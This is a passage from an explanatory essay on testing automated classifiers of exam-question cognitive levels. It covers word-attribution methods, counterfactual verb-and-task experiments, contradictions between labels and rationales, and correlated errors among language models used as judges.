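Here $P(w, c)$ is the share of questions that contain the word $w$ and have the label $c$, and the denominator is the share expected by chance. For example, if "len" appears in 1 percent of questions and 20 percent of questions are labeled Application, 0.2 percent would have both by chance. If 0.8 percent do, the ratio is 4, and its logarithm is the PMI.

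The words most closely tied to Application included "len", "int", "temp" and "return", which come from program code and which software had misidentified as verbs. The classifier tended to give the label "Application" to questions that contained code, and also to "how to" questions. The second tendency may often be reasonable, since "how to" usually introduces a procedure, but code can appear in a question at any level. Someone might paste in a function and ask what "len" stands for, which only calls for recall.

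The classifier's average F1 across the levels was 0.84 on held-out exam questions and 0.48 on 300 YouTube questions that three graduate students had labeled. Of the YouTube questions, 214 were irrelevant to any Bloom level, and the classifier often put relevant questions in that category too. It found only 4 of the 27 Comprehension questions and 3 of the 17 Analysis questions. The drop in F1 came mainly from the classifier's failure to recognize informal questions, and only partly from confusion between levels.

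PMI can show that a word and a label tend to occur together across thousands of questions, but not that the word caused the label. "Len" may appear alongside brackets and equals signs that influence the classifier more. A token attribution could separate these possibilities for a single question, but one question is weak evidence for a general claim about the classifier.

### "Can", "way" and "happen"

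*Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* used LIME to explain a Bloom classifier and found some puzzling attributions. The most indicative words for Synthesis, a level of the 1956 taxonomy that roughly corresponds to Create, included "can", "way" and "happen". For Evaluation, they included "why", "justification" and "unnecessary". A lecturer might accept "justification" as a sign of Evaluation, but "can" appears in questions at every level.

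Two of the Synthesis words, "can" and "happen", may well come from a question printed in the study: "What can happen if people are exposed to antibiotics at a young age?" The classifier labeled this question Synthesis. The recorded answer is that early exposure goes with increased body mass, which a student could find in the accompanying text or remember from it, without creating anything. If "can" and "happen" did produce the label, LIME exposed a bad cue.

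There is some reason to think that verbs and other surface cues drive the label. Synthesis questions often ask what somebody could do, as in the study's example, "How can computers be made to work more effectively?" A classifier could learn to associate "can" with that level and then mislabel factual questions that contain the word. LIME also reliably found planted words in some of Bastings and colleagues' tests.

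But the words might be noise, because LIME ranks the words of any question, even one where no word matters much. The researchers trained the classifier on exam questions and then applied it to other kinds, including jokes and questions about encyclopedia articles. Its confidence may have been low on many of these, so that removing almost any word could shift its prediction. The study gives examples of indicative words but reports no test of whether they are stable or whether changing them changes the label.

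Rerunning LIME with different random deletions would show whether "can" and "happen" still rank highest. If they did, that would rule out some of the noise, but they could also rank highest because deleting them makes the sentence odd every time. A better test would be to reword the question naturally without those words, for example as "What does early exposure to antibiotics do to people?" If the Synthesis score fell much further than it did after other harmless changes, the cue would probably be real.

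Adding the cue to a question should also raise its Synthesis score. "What is the result of adding an entry to a full stack?" and "What can happen if a program adds an entry to a full stack?" have the same answer, overflow. If the second scored higher, and similar pairs gave the same result, "can happen" would clearly be influencing the classifier.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applied deletion tests to a different educational task, in which models score teaching quality by a rubric. Removing sentences that SHAP had identified typically changed the scores more, and more coherently, than removing those in language models' rationales. The SHAP attributions also transferred well between models. The same test of transfer could be applied to the Synthesis words. If "can" is a cue in the training questions, other classifiers trained on those questions should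 respond to it too, whereas an accident of one LIME run shouldn't carry over.

A word that affects the label may still not explain why one level was chosen over another. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) applied LIME and SHAP to Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries. Both methods highlighted words closely associated with the correct category, but classifiers tended to confuse categories whose highlighted words overlapped. "Compare" is associated with both Understand and Analyze, so highlighting it explains little about the choice between them.

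### Experiments that change the wording

The direct way to test whether a verb drives the label is to change the verb, but no published study appears to have done this systematically with a Bloom classifier. Wang and colleagues blame trigger verbs for some of the language models' errors, but they report no experiment that changes those verbs. Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge that typical verbs could explain their probe's accuracy. Their word-count baseline (73 percent) addresses this only indirectly, because they didn't mask the verbs in the questions the language models read.

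In *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025) enlarged a training set of 600 sentences by adding copies in which a random word was replaced with a synonym. This raised the accuracy of a support vector machine from 0.75 to 0.94, according to their results table, although their discussion mentions gains of only 5 to 10 percent. Such training could make a classifier less dependent on exact words, but the study doesn't measure this because it never compares the labels of the original and altered sentences.

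Kumar and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen synonym can change the cognitive intent of a question. Replacing "compare" with "equate", for example, would produce a different task. Anyone who swaps verbs as a test therefore has to check that the question still requires the same thinking.

*From Execution to Education* (2026) had language models rewrite programming tasks to make them easier or lower their Bloom level. The study suggests that the models sometimes made a task more explicit or changed its format while the main reasoning stayed the same. Such rewrites would be useful for testing whether a classifier's label also stays the same. But they would badly mislead an experimenter who assumed that the level had fallen because the model had been told to lower it.

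### A four-cell test for the stacks item

A fair test has to change the verb and the task separately. For the stacks item, the experimenter can change the task by giving the classifier one of two notes about chapter 3. According to one note, the table lists the differences between stacks and queues, and according to the other, it describes each structure separately. To change the verb, the experimenter replaces "Compare stacks and queues" with "State how stacks and queues differ". "State" was one of the verbs most closely tied to Knowledge in the exam questions that Ming and colleagues used.

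The combinations give four cells. "Higher" means any level above Remember, which avoids the dispute over whether comparing belongs to Understand or Analyze. Students have read the chapter but don't have it with them in the exam.

| What changes | Table in chapter 3 | Item | Label if the task decides | Label if the verb decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Lists the differences | Compare stacks and queues, as in the table in chapter 3. | Remember | Higher |
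| Verb only | Lists the differences | State how stacks and queues differ, as in the table in chapter 3. | Remember | Remember |
| Task only | Describes each separately | Compare stacks and queues, as in the table in chapter 3. | Higher | Higher |
| Both | Describes each separately | State how stacks and queues differ, as in the table in chapter 3. | Higher | Remember |

A classifier that relies on the task should keep its label when only the verb changes and raise it when only the task changes. A classifier that relies on the verb should lower its label when "State" replaces "Compare" and keep it regardless of the note about the table. If all four labels are the same, neither change is enough to alter the label, and the classifier may be relying on something else, such as the topic.

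Many classifiers will probably use both kinds of information, so scores are more informative than labels. Let $s$ be the classifier's combined score for the five levels above Remember. The effect of the verb is the average difference that it makes with each table:

$$\text{verb effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(s_{\text{compare, lists}} - s_{\text{state, lists}}) + (s_{\text{compare, separate}} - s_{\text{state, separate}})\bigr]$$

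The task effect is the average difference that the table makes with each verb:

$$\text{task effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(s_{\text{compare, separate}} - s_{\text{compare, lists}}) + (s_{\text{state, separate}} - s_{\text{state, lists}})\bigr]$$

Suppose the scores, in the order of the table, are 0.85, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.30. The verb effect is (0.65 + 0.60) / 2, or about 0.63, and the task effect is (0.05 + 0.10) / 2, or about 0.08. The note affects this classifier's score, but the verb affects it about eight times as much. The results should include all four scores, because an average can hide a verb effect that appears with one table but not the other.

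A highlight on "Compare" fits both hypotheses, because the item has no task without its verb. The two hypotheses predict different changes in the four-cell test, where every version is a question that a lecturer could set. The test also covers the important case in which the verb and the task indicate different levels. Accuracy on ordinary questions often doesn't cover this case, because the verb and the task usually indicate the same level.

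One item isn't enough, since the classifier might handle questions about stacks unusually. An institution could write 100 sets of four, with several verbs and topics, and have lecturers agree on the levels before anyone runs the classifier. If changing only the verb altered the label in 60 sets and changing only the task altered it in 10, the margins of error would be about 10 and 6 percentage points, so the difference would be clear. Each set should also include a trivial change, such as "queues and stacks" for "stacks and queues", to show how often the label changes when neither the verb nor the task does.

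The same method works for cues that are hard to show with highlights. To test length, the experimenter could add about 120 characters of irrelevant background to a recall question, roughly the difference in average length between Remember and Analyze questions in Botas and colleagues' collection. To test format, the experimenter could rewrite a fill-in-the-blank question as an ordinary question with the same answer. Neither change should alter the label.

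A small classifier trained only on short exam questions may ignore the note about chapter 3 because its training data included no such notes. The test would then understate what the classifier could learn, but it would still be a fair test of its current use. A lecturer who gives it the stacks item, with or without the note, can't rely on it to detect that the answer is in the table.

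## What agreement and contradiction between the signals show

A classifier that ignores the table in chapter 3 can still write a rationale that mentions it. If the label is "Analyze" but the rationale describes students reproducing the table, a lecturer can see that something is wrong without special tools. Software can also check for such contradictions, and the certification scheme withholds its green mark when it finds one. Agreement between the label, rationale and highlights is harder to interpret.

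### Kinds of contradiction

A rationale contradicts the label most plainly when it supports a different level. For the stacks item, a classifier might answer "Analyze" but explain that "students who have learned the table only need to repeat it." In milder cases, the rationale fails to support the label. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) had a model predict grammatical features of languages. In one case, the model chose a value but gave "Insufficient direct evidence" as its only reason.

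A rationale can also fit the label but misdescribe the item. If the rationale for the stacks item mentions the running times of two programs, anyone can see the mistake, because the item contains no programs. A reader would need the book to notice a false claim that the table describes each structure separately. In a real example from Fox and colleagues, Coteach, an AI tool for mathematics teachers, wrongly said that routine algorithms couldn't solve the task "True or false? 4/100 < 4/96".

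Finally, a rationale may cite words that the attribution ranks low. In an earlier invented example, "Compare" had a Shapley value of 0.54 and the phrase about chapter 3 only 0.06. If that classifier's rationale relied on the chapter phrase, it would conflict with those scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) measures such conflicts by comparing the words that drive a model's answer with those that drive its explanation. It warns that the two sets can differ even in a model that does well on other measures of consistency.

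This conflict is the hardest to interpret because the attribution may be the misleading signal. The second invented classifier, for example, relied on the chapter phrase despite the same low score. Rerunning a classifier without the phrase would show whether the classifier relies on it.

### How contradictions arise

Some contradictions come from the software around the model. Suppose a model gives "Analyze" a probability of 0.55 and "Remember" 0.45. A program may draw the label at random with those probabilities, while the rationale comes from a separate draw in which the model has already picked a level to defend. If $p$ is the probability of "Analyze", the two draws disagree with probability

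$$2p(1-p)$$

If a model chooses between two answers and picks one with probability $p$, a label and a rationale sampled independently will support different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is about 0.50 when $p$ is 0.55 and about 0.10 when $p$ is 0.95. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports mismatches between a separately sampled label and its rationale in 27.2 percent of decisions under one condition and 3.3 percent under another. Such a mismatch can be a sign that the model was close to undecided, but it is not evidence of faulty reasoning.

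A model that gives its label before its rationale may also notice the table too late to change the label.

Training can also leave contradictions in place. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) notes that when developers reward only the final answer, a model earns the same reward whether or not its rationale fits that answer. Training on rationales written to match the correct answers raised consistency by about 7 percentage points compared with answer-only rewards. This makes contradictions rarer, but a model could also learn from it to match its rationale to its label when both are wrong.

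In language assessment, *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) found that the model's rationales for learners' speech almost never implied the opposite of its own label. But for weaker speakers, the model often wrote a neutral rationale where human raters had given a negative label.

### Eleven AI tools and twelve mathematics tasks

Fox and colleagues provide the closest evidence on cognitive levels. They gave eleven AI tools the Task Analysis Guide and twelve mathematics tasks that trained experts had already classified, three in each of the guide's four categories. Six of the tools were general-purpose, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and five were educational products, such as Khanmigo and Coteach.

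On average the tools named the right category for about 62 percent of tasks, compared with 25 percent for guessing. DeepSeek did best, with 83 percent. The education products did only slightly better than the general-purpose ones (63 versus 61 percent). Accuracy depended much more on the category.

| Category | Correct | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 44% | Procedures without Connections |
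| Procedures without Connections | 100% | None |
| Procedures with Connections | 75% | Procedures without Connections and Doing Mathematics (equally often) |
| Doing Mathematics | 27% | Procedures with Connections |

The tools tended to choose the two middle categories, and ChatGPT never chose either of the outer ones. But the tools were asked only whether a task's demand was high or low, and they got that wrong just six times. Asking for one of the four categories might have produced better labels. The tools also ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages are probably out of date.

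Experts then examined the tools' reasoning for the six serious errors. They scored how the tool had handled each characteristic of the correct category, from 0 (not addressed) through 1 (addressed but incorrect) and 2 (partly correct) to 3 (correct). Coteach's remark about 4/100 and 4/96 got a 2 because the experts agreed that people don't commonly memorize this comparison, but not with the claim about routine algorithms. Most scores fell between 1 and 2, so the tools' reasoning usually addressed the relevant characteristics but was wrong or only partly correct about them. Fox and colleagues conclude that the tools gave too much weight to surface features, such as an explicit mention of a procedure.

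That conclusion fits the evidence on verbs, but it rests on six explanations of three tasks, all chosen because the label was wrong. Their discussion extends the finding to correct classifications, though the coding they describe covers only the errors. Without scores for the explanations of correct labels, we can't tell whether bad reasoning is a sign of a wrong label.

One of the six shows why a contradiction check would not have helped much. The task tells students to "set up a proportion and solve it" to estimate the number of defective light bulbs in a batch, and then to compare the result with a limit of 4 percent. Claude classified it as Procedures without Connections, because the task prescribes the method and requires no explanation. The rationale supports the label at every point and is reasonable, since the guide lists a procedure that the task "specifically called for" as a mark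 of that category. The experts, however, chose Procedures with Connections. Fox and colleagues didn't measure how often experts agree on these tasks, so this one may be a borderline case.

Choosing the tools' most common published label for each task gives the right answer for seven of the twelve tasks, or 58 percent, which is slightly worse than the average tool and much worse than DeepSeek. All eleven tools agreed on three tasks and were right each time. Ten of the eleven agreed on two other tasks. The majority was right about finding a decimal and a percent with a 10 × 10 grid, but wrong about writing and explaining an equation for the price of T-shirts, which the experts class as Doing Mathematics.

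### Code reviews that contradict their verdicts

Much larger samples exist in other fields. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement, using more than 700 tasks that each had a correct program and a buggy one. The models answered yes or no and then explained their answer, and a longer prompt also asked for a fix. GPT-4o, one of the five models, then judged whether each explanation supported the verdict, contradicted it or was too unclear to tell.

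Jin and Chen report counts of contradictory or unclear explanations. On MBPP, the largest of their three collections, GPT-4o gave 10 such explanations and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 141 with the shorter prompt. The published error figures imply about 530 pairs of programs, so the rates would be roughly 1 and 13 percent if every verdict came with an explanation. When the prompt also asked for a fix, Gemini's count fell to 97 but Claude's rose from 60 to 89. On QuixBugs, which has only about 80 programs, the same request raised Mistral's count from 2 to 18.

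The models also contradicted themselves in different directions. In 93 percent of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected a program but approved of it in the explanation. In 88 percent of Gemini's, it accepted a program and then described defects in it. A reviewer who finds a contradiction therefore has to know which model produced it before assuming that the verdict is too lenient or too strict.

GPT-4o rarely gave contradictory or unclear explanations, but many of its verdicts were wrong. On HumanEval, a collection of 164 programming tasks, it wrongly rejected 96 of the correct programs (58.5 percent) when it had to explain its verdicts. Only 11 of its explanations for all the programs, correct and buggy, were contradictory or unclear, so at least 85 of the 96 wrong rejections came with an explanation that supported them.

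Many of those explanations contradicted the task instead. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections across all models. Nearly half were claims of a logic error in the program, often without an example that could show it. Another 14 percent relied on an invented requirement, and 12 percent on a misread one. Finding these mistakes requires comparing the explanation with the requirement and the program, which is much more work than comparing it with a yes-or-no answer.

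A model can reach the right verdict but give a wrong reason for it. When the models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations described the symptom correctly in 91 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and collection, but matched the recorded type of bug in only 38 to 75 percent. In one example, a program that should count the digits of a number stopped its loop at 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that stopping condition but called the bug missing logic, whereas the recorded type was a wrong value. A programmer could have fixed the code from this explanation, so some of the mismatches may be due more to the categories than to the models' reasoning.

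*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much such coding depends on instructions. A language model and native speakers of eleven languages judged solutions to mathematics problems. They agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (a kappa of 0.93), but hardly at all on whether the solver had noticed a detail and then dropped it (0.09). When Beesetty gave the model the same instructions as the speakers, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, about as high as the agreement between the two groups of speakers. An institution that wants software to flag contradictory rationales should therefore first test the flagging instructions on rationales that lecturers have coded.

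### Right and wrong reasons for reading a mammogram

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with rationales when either could be right or wrong. Four models read breast X-rays and chose a category on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 0 to 6 and guides the patient's next steps. They also stated their confidence and gave a one-sentence reason. Software identified the category each reason supported and agreed with a human reader on 81 percent of 120 reasons.

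The table shows the four combinations for MedGemma, the most accurate of the models on this scale. The figures follow from its published accuracies.

| | Rationale right | Rationale wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Answer right* | 34% | 8% |
| *Answer wrong* | 2% | 56% |

For the other three models, both the answer and the rationale were wrong in 83 to 92 percent of cases. Every model gave a right rationale with a wrong answer in under 5 percent of cases, so reading the rationale would seldom have helped correct the answer. On a second task, rating breast density, both were wrong in 52 to 67 percent of cases.

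Suppose a hospital kept only the MedGemma answers whose rationale supported the same category. If the answer and rationale named the same wrong category whenever both were wrong, 34 of every 90 kept answers would be right. That is 38 percent, which is lower than MedGemma's overall accuracy of 42 percent. The true figure would be somewhat higher if the answer and rationale named different wrong categories in some of the 56 percent of cases where both were wrong, because the check would reject those answers.

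The check can also miss a contradiction between an answer and the content of its reason. One X-ray belonged to category 0, which means more imaging is needed. InternVL answered 0, but its reason described a normal breast, which is category 1. The software still counted the two as agreeing. MedGemma also described a normal breast and answered 1, so its answer was consistent with its reason but wrong. A program that only checks whether a rationale contains the word "Analyze" would similarly miss the contradiction if the rationale went on to describe recall.

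These were small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none did better on this scale than always choosing the most common category. Larger models might produce very different proportions. When Nam and colleagues blanked the X-ray, removed it or replaced it with an unrelated photograph, MedGemma still chose a BI-RADS category every time, with an average confidence of about 95 out of 100. Similarly, a classifier that has never seen chapter 3 can give the stacks item a label, a high confidence and a matching reason.

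### How much agreement should raise confidence

The value of agreement depends on how often the signals also agree when the label is wrong. Suppose a classifier's labels are right for 75 percent of items, and its rationale supports 90 percent of the right labels. Let $w$ be the share of wrong labels that the rationale also supports. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a label is right when the rationale supports it is

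$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times w}$$

If $w$ is 0.3, the result is 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.90. Now suppose the label and the rationale share a cue, the verb "Compare", which produces the label "Analyze" and also prompts the model to write about relating properties. If this raises $w$ to 0.8, the result is 0.675 / 0.875, or about 0.77, barely above the lecturer's initial 0.75. The table shows the results for 1,000 items.

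| | $w$ = 0.3 | $w$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels that the rationale supports | 675 | 675 |
| Wrong labels that the rationale supports | 75 | 200 |
| *Chance that a supported label is right* | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Right labels that the rationale contradicts | 75 | 75 |
| Wrong labels that the rationale contradicts | 175 | 50 |
| *Chance that a contradicted label is right* | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A contradiction is still a good reason to review an item in the right-hand column, since 40 percent of the contradicted labels are wrong, compared with 25 percent of all labels. But reviewing only the contradicted items would find just 50 of the 250 wrong labels.

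Adding more signals of the same kind helps little. Each agreeing signal multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.9 / $w$. The odds start at 3 to 1. One signal with $w$ = 0.3 triples them to 9 to 1, which is the probability of 0.90 in the table. A signal with $w$ = 0.8 multiplies them by only 1.125, so three such signals raise the probability to 0.81, and reaching 0.90 takes about nine. These figures assume that each signal adds new evidence. If all the signals respond to "Compare", the second and third add almost nothing.

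An institution can estimate $w$ for its own classifier. If lecturers label 200 items without seeing the classifier's output and find that 50 of the classifier's labels are wrong, and the rationale supports 40 of those 50, $w$ is about 0.8, with a margin of error of 0.11. The institution can't estimate $w$ from right labels alone.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) gives some evidence that agreement is informative. It compared the words in explanations with those that a simple, transparent classifier counted for or against each prediction. Explanations of correct predictions mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing words than explanations of wrong predictions. But a simple word-based classifier of cognitive levels would probably count "Compare" as support for "Analyze", so "Analyze" would look well supported for the stacks item whatever the table contains.

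### Errors that models share

A second model is a more promising check than a rationale from the first, but its errors may not be independent of the first model's either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a combination much like the certification pipeline. They compared two classifiers, which output probabilities without text, with language models that judged the same essays, answers and chatbot replies. The language models repeated 96.0 percent of one classifier's most confident errors and 86.5 percent of the other's. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about 50 percent.

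Confident errors matter most here because they pass a threshold such as 0.90. Some of the shared errors may come from the rubrics, since the human raters could have followed unwritten conventions. A lecturer whose own conventions for "compare" aren't in the prompt would have the same problem.

Choosing more accurate models from different companies does not solve the problem either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different providers.

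In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three current models diagnose why students went wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with each other considerably more (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78) than with the diagnoses two human raters had settled on (0.52 to 0.60). A majority vote of the models reached 0.57, no better than the best single model. All three tended to wrongly diagnose a gap in the student's understanding. In one excerpt, the recording cut off before the student finished, and all three models diagnosed such a gap even though the human raters decided they couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

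The human raters agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences (0.59), so their diagnosis is open to dispute. But the right response to the excerpt with the missing ending was clearly to withhold a label, as it would be for the stacks item without the book, and three matching answers hid this.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had labeled. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

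$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Unanimity was thus still a good sign, but with nearly one error in eleven it would be a weak basis for a certificate.

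*LearnOpt* (2026) had two small models sort exam questions by cognitive level, with categories such as applying a formula and integrating two concepts. The models agreed on 50 of 74 questions, a kappa of 0.51, and there were no human labels for comparison. The paper suggests that 0.51 is probably a lower bound on the reliability of its categories. That doesn't follow, because two models that respond to the same wording can agree more with each other than either would with a teacher.

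### What a contradiction check catches

A contradiction check is good at catching accidents, such as a label drawn separately from its rationale, a verdict that the model's own explanation undermines, or a rationale about the wrong question. It takes little effort and can be done without knowing whether the rationale is faithful. It also works on a single answer, unlike the prediction test, which needs altered versions of each item.

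Comparing the signals misses errors they share. For the stacks item, the label, the rationale and the highlight can all be based on the verb, and so can a second model's label. A program would then find no contradiction, even if the table listed every difference.

The best remedy is a check that fails for different reasons than the model does. Jin and Chen tried one on language models that review code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran the original and the fix on test cases, and reversed the rejection if the tests showed that the fix was unnecessary or harmful. On MBPP, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 69 to 29 percent, though slightly more buggy programs were accepted. The tests were imperfect, but they didn't depend on how the model had interpreted the requirement.

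A lecturer can check an exam question's level by reading chapter 3, even though there are no test cases to run. The lecturer may still misjudge the level, perhaps by forgetting what students learned in an earlier course, but the word "Compare" would not cause that mistake. The lecturer's agreement would therefore be stronger evidence than another matching rationale.
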